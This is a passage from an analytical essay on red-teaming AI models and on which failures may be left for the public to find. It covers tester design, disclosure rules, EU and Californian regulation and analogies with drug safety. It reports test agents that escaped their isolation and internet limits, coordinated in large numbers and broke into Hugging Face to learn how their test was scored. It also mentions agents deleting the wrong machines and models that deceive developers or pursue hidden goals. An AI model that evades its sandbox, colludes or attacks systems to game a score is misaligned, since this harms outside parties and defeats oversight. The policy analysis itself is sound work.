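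Testers who choose their own targets often end up like the 40 engineers. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming methods, explains that people drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Testers also draw on their own experience, so testers with similar backgrounds miss similar failures. A developer can counter this by assigning areas to testers and paying more for failures nobody has reported yet, but it should still let some testers explore freely.

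The developer also has to decide how long each tester gets. Ten testers working for 16 weeks put in as much time as 40 testers working for four. The ten would probably find fewer of the failures that show in a single answer, but they might notice safeguards weakening in long conversations. A reasonable compromise is to keep a handful of people testing for months and give everyone else a few weeks.

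Automated tests can also waste effort by sampling many answers to few prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the effective number of independent trials as *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). If a developer samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts and ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to only about 917 independent ones. The paper recommends that developers publish these numbers with every clean result, and notes that they already have the data.

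### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams work separately, comparing their findings can show roughly how many failures both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team's 40 are about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together the teams found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. The overlap could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance, which would have changed the estimated total to 133 or 80.

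Similar teams make the estimate too low. Suppose there really are 100 failures, but the teams have the same training and try the same tricks, so they share 24 finds instead of 12. The estimated total falls to 50. Since the teams have found 46 different failures, the developer thinks only four remain, when there are 54.

This can happen even if the teams never speak to each other, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose that, of the 100 failures, each team finds 60% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 35 failures and the two teams share about 18.5, so the estimated total is only 66.

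The opposite error occurs if the developer sends the teams to different areas. A chemistry team and a hacking team may find none of the same failures, and the formula then gives no answer. Spreading testers out finds more failures but makes it harder to estimate how many remain. A developer could give most testers separate areas and have two teams with different backgrounds cover a few of the same ones. Even in those shared areas, it would be safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, because some failures will be hard for both teams to find.

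### Letting findings travel

A failure in one company's model often exists in others. For example, many of the attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest also worked against other models. But an outsider who finds such an attack may tell only one company, or nobody, because trying to get past safeguards can break the company's terms of use.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for such testing. The proposal's most important condition was that the developer shouldn't have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, as Meta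 and Anthropic did at the time.

Developers can reasonably object that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Some of the most dangerous accounts that Anthropic banned looked ordinary by the usual measures, and a company that can't suspend a suspicious account may let a real attack continue. An independent body could reduce the risk by vetting researchers before they start, though that would exclude amateurs who find jailbreaks by accident.

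In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed a common form for reporting flaws, and a way to send each report to every developer it affects. A useful form would give the model version, the exact prompts, how often the failure recurs, the likely harm, and any other models that have the same flaw. A developer could then reproduce the failure without a long correspondence. However, attackers could use a report of an unfixed flaw, and sending it to ten companies makes a leak more likely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix flaws before assessors publish them. Private disclosure to the affected developers, with a fixed date for publication, would address most of this concern.

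Adoption has been partial. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale for grading jailbreaks, which could become part of a common form. Governments have meanwhile focused on what developers must report.

### What European and Californian rules ask

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is voluntary, and CSET describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. California's SB 53 is a state law.

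| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Developers that sign it | Developers of frontier models |
| Independent outside testing | Required, with two exemptions | Not required |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Under the Code, evaluators should get enough computing power, access to versions with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning. They should also get enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission. Industry critics argued that such terms went far beyond existing practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules.

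The first exemption is for a developer that searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. The think tank interface had argued that this should be the only exemption. The Code also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, a model must do no better on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different danger. This avoids repeating expensive tests for trivial updates. But the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might well have qualified, because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle.

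The required tests also concern "systemic" risks, mainly weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. So a developer could follow the Code fully and still miss most of the failures that ordinary users would find.

The Code's incident reporting is broader. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must also report suspected involvement if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a final report that includes the root cause. Developers also agree to look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting harm by not looking for it.

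SB 53 sets a higher bar for reporting. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this excludes risks from information people could get in much the same form elsewhere. Loss of control over a model is also reportable, but only if it causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it wouldn't be reportable as a loss of control, whereas the EU Code explicitly covers serious cyberattacks.

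Before deploying a new frontier model, developers in California must also disclose in a published report whether they used outside evaluators (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*), but they can comply by saying they used none.

Both sets of rules let outsiders report incidents. Developers that sign the Code must tell users and other third parties which reporting channels are available. In California, members of the public can report directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services. However, the law, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires the office to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, so other developers will learn little from any single incident.

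The Code goes a little further towards protecting testers. One of its signs of a good safety culture is that the developer does not retaliate against people who did work for it and then told the authorities about systemic risks. This could cover a contracted tester, but not someone who finds a jailbreak without working for the developer.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop a launch

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results (OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)). That removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but assessors may still hope for another contract. Developers could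 instead pay into a common fund and let another body choose the testers.

Control over publication may matter more than money. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing and to keep what they learn from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, give assessors more freedom. Transluce takes no fee and has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI covers computing costs, approves Transluce's staff and can ask for redactions. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't allow OpenAI to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

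Transluce still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its work led OpenAI to withhold a model, Transluce might be unable to tell the public why. It can give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't give it the power to delay a launch.

Researchers also criticised the limits on who the assessors can talk to. A September letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set conditions for embedding evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could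 read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The limits seem to make failures harder to find, because employees often know where the existing tests are weak.

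Insiders aren't necessarily freer to object than outside testers. Feffer and colleagues warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from recommending that a company block a release. But OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, which shows that internal findings can stop a release. A developer could rely less on goodwill by writing down before testing which results would delay the launch, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

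### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about how freely the company's employees can work with outside testers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that, at OpenAI's request, investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI didn't disclose the details or link the firings to METR.

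The researchers gave a different account of each case:

- Korbak reported being told, verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.
- Wang was told it was for accessing an executive's email. Wang says that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked, and that Wang reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
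- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information to the press about new, less monitorable models. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies on the METR investigation while the company was still writing them.

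Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence OpenAI has kept private. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may tell assessors less. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which would help whichever account is true. They also feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR in the November pilot. However, Korbak called Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

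### What testing costs

Feffer and colleagues found that none of the red-teaming case studies they reviewed gave complete costs. The prizes in the programmes described earlier give a partial picture:

| Programme | Prizes paid or offered | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifier bounty | $95,000 | $20 per hour of testers' effort |
| Gray Swan's contest for AI agents, 2025 | $171,800 | $2.80 per successful attack |
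| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest | $40,000 | $4.60 per successful attack |

These rates leave out the cost of staff, judging and computing power. They also understate the cost of finding new failures through contests, because many of the successful attacks were variations on the same idea.

Automated analysis is much cheaper than human review. Anthropic's Clio grouped 100,000 conversations for about $49, whereas paying people $20 an hour to read them, at two minutes per conversation, would cost about $67,000. A developer could run such a system on all its testers' conversations and have people review only the strange ones.

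### Gaps that no design closes

Even with better design, a small group of testers can't produce as many conversations as the public. If 1,000 testers each had 20 conversations a day for the Code's 20 business days, they would produce 400,000 conversations and have about a 33% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. A service with 10 million conversations a day handles that many in about an hour. Automated prompts can match the public's volume but may not match its variety.

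A developer also cannot speed up a harm that takes a year to develop. Even in a year-long trial, the volunteers would know that someone was watching over them, and the developer would have to step in if one began to lose touch with reality.

Some failures depend on the public having the product, as when Grok took its surname from a meme about its own earlier posts. Testers can invent similar situations, but they have to guess which ones the public will create.

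## Which failures is it acceptable to find through the public?

Testing with limited access will always miss some failures, so a developer that releases a model relies on the public to find the rest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what harm each failure can do to people before the developer fixes it.

### What makes a failure tolerable

Whether it is acceptable to find a failure through the public depends mostly on the worst harm a single occurrence could cause. Google's AI-generated advice to put glue on pizza was absurd enough that most readers would ignore it. But if a model gives a capable person the missing step for adapting bird flu to mammals, that one answer could contribute to a pandemic.

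It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A recent backup would have limited the damage when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, so a developer can make some failures more tolerable without changing the model. The developer also needs to be able to reverse the release. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not have recalled an open-weight model, because people would have had their own copies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law journal article, describes a tension between the conditions that help society learn about a technology's risks and those that help it control them. Open-weight release is an extreme case because it lets the most people study a model but leaves the developer with the least control.

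The public can only find failures that people notice. Google soon heard about the answer that recommended eating rocks, but less obvious errors in AI Overviews lasted for years. Releasing a product to find errors that people overlook exposes users to harm and teaches the developer little.

Even a visible failure can spread faster than the developer corrects it. Grok generated an estimated 270,000 sexualised images a day, so every day xAI took to respond added many victims. Copies can also keep circulating after the developer fixes the model.

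Finally, the people harmed may never have agreed to the risk. The volunteers in Google's Search Labs had signed up for an experiment, but many of the women in Grok's pictures had nothing to do with Grok. Even agreement can mean very little, because a person who clicks "accept" and later starts to lose touch with reality could not have judged that risk beforehand.

A developer should weigh these considerations by how severe the harm could be, rather than simply add them up. If one occurrence could be catastrophic, it doesn't help much that the failure would be easy to see or that the user had accepted the terms of service. For small harms, consent matters less. A person insulted by a chatbot in public hasn't agreed to it, but most people would tolerate a few such insults to have a useful product.

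### Counting the harm before a fix

The harm from a failure is roughly interactions per day × failure rate × harm per event × days until it is fixed. With 10 million interactions a day, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions and lasts three days causes 30 events. If each event is a bad recipe that wastes $10 of food, the total is $300, which is a small cost for finding the fault. If each event is a fatal dose, 30 people die before the fault is fixed.

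Releasing the model more slowly prevents only part of this harm. Suppose that at full release the failure occurs 10 times a day, and that one in 20 people who encounter it report it. The developer gets its first report after 20 events on average, which takes two days, and another 10 events occur during the day it spends on a fix. If the developer had released the model to only 1% of users, the first report would have taken 200 days but still come after about 20 events. The smaller release prevents nearly all of the 10 events during the repair but none of the 20 before it. Making failures easier to notice and report would prevent more. If everyone reported the failure, the developer would learn of it from the first event.

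But the failure would still have to happen once before anyone could report it, so a developer that relies on the public to find it must be able to accept at least one occurrence, unless people usually notice the failure before it does any damage. A cook who laughs at the advice about glue has found a fault without being harmed, but a person who wants working instructions for a weapon and gets them will not report it.

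The estimate can be badly wrong if the harm varies a lot between events. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 events cost $10 each, and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $10,010, so the expected harm from 30 events is about $300,000. But there is a 97% chance that all 30 will cost $10 each, in which case the developer will conclude that the failure costs $300 and is hardly worth fixing.

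The "days until fixed" are also misleading for very rare catastrophes, because a developer can't fix a failure until someone has seen it. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion interactions would stay in the product until it happened, and it has about a 31% chance of happening at least once over a year of use. A developer that assumes it can fix the failure in three days would expect only 0.003 events.

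Expected harm, even when estimated correctly, doesn't reflect whether anyone could learn from a failure. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 30 million people has the same expected death toll as 30 accidents that each kill one person. After the accidents, a developer can find the cause and prevent more of them, but the larger disaster might leave nobody able to use the lesson. Estimates of such small chances are also the least reliable, because they rest on theory rather than counted events. It therefore seems reasonable to set a limit on the worst outcome first and use expected harm only for failures below that limit.

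### Trial and error, and where it stops working

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues that taking risks makes life safer, even though some harm results, because people learn from their errors and recover in better shape. The chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* compares anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear. Wildavsky thinks resilience is the worse strategy only if people know what will go wrong, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge.

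AI developers seldom know all this, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. Wildavsky also argues that organisations that have never faced adversity can hardly become resilient, so a company that never released anything might handle its first serious failure badly.

Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and critics have mostly disagreed about how often. In a review of the book, Katzman (1988) replied that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general capacity to respond. Katzman thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies that couldn't cause catastrophes, and that a capacity to respond might be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. This advice is hard to apply to advanced AI, which is unfamiliar and might cause a catastrophe. Katzman also observed that people are least willing to accept a beneficial technology when the harm falls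 on a few victims, and suggested compensating them. A developer could compensate people for lost files or stolen money, but could not adequately compensate for a death.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the US regulated technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals, and they name four problems that can make trial and error fail: an error may affect a very large area, its consequences may be irreversible, evidence of it may take decades to appear, and there may be too many possible hazards to watch. For example, persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

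Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that regulators had done their job badly, but by 1988 the US had avoided the catastrophes that many people had predicted. They concede that this may have been luck, or that some harm had yet to emerge. But they also found that regulators, instead of only waiting for accidents, built in protection against the worst cases, often erred on the side of caution, tested for harm where they could, and tried to set priorities among the risks. An AI developer could take most of these steps before releasing anything.

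Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, applies a similar argument to AI. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If this works for AI, Wentworth argues, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. An AI might become far more capable in one sudden step, or behave well in order to deceive its developer. But the process can also break down in more ordinary ways:

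- Training can hide problems. If people reward a model for answers that look good, training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. Wentworth compares this to a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, and so gets software that fails silently.
- Nobody may ask the right question. Someone could use an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, test it and share the plans without ever asking whether it could be turned into a bomb.
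- The harm may appear too slowly. A laboratory test of leaded petrol would have shown that engines ran more smoothly. It would have had to run for decades, at a large scale, to show what lead did to people.

Users rated some of Claude's disempowering answers highly, which shows how the first of these could happen. A developer that trained on those ratings could make the problem worse while its satisfaction figures improved.

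One reply is that feedback comes in degrees. Researchers can often turn a problem that looks impossible to test into one they can practise on, for example by training a small model to deceive and then trying to catch it. The first dangerous system may have to work the first time, but developers can still learn from many safe failures beforehand. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, asks whether a developer could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that always does. It still says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

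These replies are good reasons to experiment, but they don't show that the experiments must involve the public. Wildavsky's argument has the same gap. People need to make errors to learn from them, but they can make many of those errors in a laboratory or with volunteers.

### What drug regulators leave to the public

Drug regulators have long relied on the public to find some failures, but only after trials have looked for the common ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines based on studies of several hundred to several thousand patients, according to its *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*. Because these studies can't reveal every side effect, the agency keeps collecting reports after approval. Manufacturers of prescription medicines must report adverse events, while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily.

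EMA's *ICH E1 population exposure*, an international guideline, says that trials with 300 to 600 patients are usually large enough to observe delayed side effects that occur in about 0.5% to 5% of people, and that some patients should take the drug for a year in case other effects appear later. With 600 patients, a trial has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 0.5% of them. For a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, the chance is about 6%.

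So regulators expect to find rarer problems after approval, and they do. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) describes a study of more than 200 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, nearly a third of which later had a safety event, such as a prominent new warning.

The vaccine RotaShield is a good example of how the system works. The US licensed it in 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. A few infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials weren't designed to measure this risk and found no statistically significant link. But experts recommended monitoring for it after the launch, the package insert listed it as a possible side effect, and a search term for it was added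 to the national reporting system. Less than a year after the launch, 15 reports were enough to suspend the vaccine's use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 infants.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines then ran much larger trials, with more than 60,000 infants in each. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that neither trial found a link, but *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies after the vaccines launched found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries. If half the infants in a trial of 60,000 got the vaccine, RotaShield's rate would have produced three extra cases on average, and the lower rate fewer than one.

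AI developers could copy two parts of this. They could list the failures they saw hints of in testing but couldn't measure, and search for them from the first day of release. OpenAI could have done this with its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update. After each serious failure that testing missed, developers could also make the next trial large enough to have caught it.

Regulators leave more to be discovered after a drug's release when patients would lose more by waiting for it. The FDA, for example, can approve cancer drugs early on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, and half of these had their first within about 2.2 years. Someone with advanced cancer may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but most people lose very little if their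 next chatbot arrives a month late.

Drugs are also easier to study than chatbots in some ways. A drug stays the same after approval, while developers change their models every few months, so a chatbot may be obsolete before its slow harms appear. Drug trials also usually have a comparison group. Without one, if 15 chatbot users have a breakdown, it's hard to say how many would have had one anyway. And a drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, whereas an AI agent can harm people who have never used it.

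### Failures that come before any release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before launch suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue its own goals during training or internal use. METR still thought pre-deployment testing was likely to be necessary, but it wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at least before widespread internal use, and to monitor what their models do inside the company. It also objected that companies that develop models in secret put the public at risk without the public's knowledge or consent.

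Eighteen months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The company was measuring several models' hacking skills with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack didn't improve their results.

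Several organisations established the facts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July and correctly described the attacker as a system of AI agents, but Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July.

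Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide the independent evidence about the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working for METR, they spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could redact confidential information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the evidence about that response is mainly the company's word.

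By that account, OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these earlier signs were, and OpenAI restarted the tests after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but no such monitoring was running on these tests. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI had been giving its customers this protection but ran the tests without it, although they might affect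 strangers.

No decision about public release would have prevented this failure. It is also left out of the share recovered, because the public was never going to use the model that did most of the damage. It still fails nearly every test of tolerability, since the victims hadn't agreed to the risk and the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI knew what was happening.

### What withholding costs

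If the danger can begin inside a company, keeping a model from the public may not make anyone much safer. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post about AI forecasting and policy, argues that delay can even make things worse. Companies increasingly use their internal models to build the next ones. If an internal model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it could pass these goals on to a much stronger successor before the public has seen either. Delaying only the public version also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Voters and governments then have less time to react, and the company has more power over them. The post guesses that programmes for selected partners, such as Project Glasswing, miss most of the benefits of public release.

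The post tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows its research and internal use. It accepts that delay probably reduces dangerous misuse in the short term. Public release also helps competitors, who can use a strong model in their own research or train on its answers, and the post says this is plausibly the biggest downside of release.

The argument about concentrated power is convincing up to a point, but the post applies it to a difficult case, tentatively arguing that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it. Immediate release would have given attackers the model before Glasswing's partners could use it to find and fix their own vulnerabilities.

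In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also doubt that restrictions can protect people for long. They estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find their security flaws. But they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months is enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to prepare for a new pathogen.

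Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. The company used an open-weight model instead, and advises other organisations to have one ready.

A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks without releasing the model. It can publish what its internal models can do, as METR recommends, and give more defenders access. A report will probably persuade fewer people than using the model would, so some loss of public understanding seems unavoidable.

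### Which failures the public can reasonably find

In the table, "only what testing misses" means the developer has tested seriously for the failure and relies on the public to find only the cases too rare or unusual to catch beforehand. "No" means the developer should not release the model until it has strong evidence that its safeguards prevent the failure, although no test can rule the failure out completely.

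| Failure | Is public discovery defensible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rude replies, silly answers and needless refusals | Yes | People notice them quickly, and they do little lasting harm |
| False answers on everyday subjects | Yes, if the developer also checks samples itself | Most do little harm, but users believe many of them |
| Wrong doses and other dangerous advice | Only what testing misses | One answer can kill, and a patient may not recognise the mistake |
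| Flattery after an update | Only what testing misses, in a staged rollout | The developer can reverse the update in days, but some users are vulnerable |
| Delusions and dependence | Only what testing misses, with active monitoring | The harm is slow, hard to see and sometimes fatal |
| Spam and ordinary fraud | Only what testing misses | The victims haven't agreed to the risk, but losses are usually limited and new schemes are hard to foresee |
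| Sexual images of real people | No | The victims haven't agreed, copies outlast any fix, and testers can easily find the fault |
| An agent deleting its user's files | Only with backups and limited permissions | These make most of the damage reversible |
| An agent attacking other people's systems | No | It harms outsiders and can spread faster than people respond |
| Help with weapons that could kill many people | No | One success could be catastrophic, and the person who gets the help will hide it |
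| Hidden goals or sabotage | No | Ordinary users may see nothing wrong, and the harm can begin before release |
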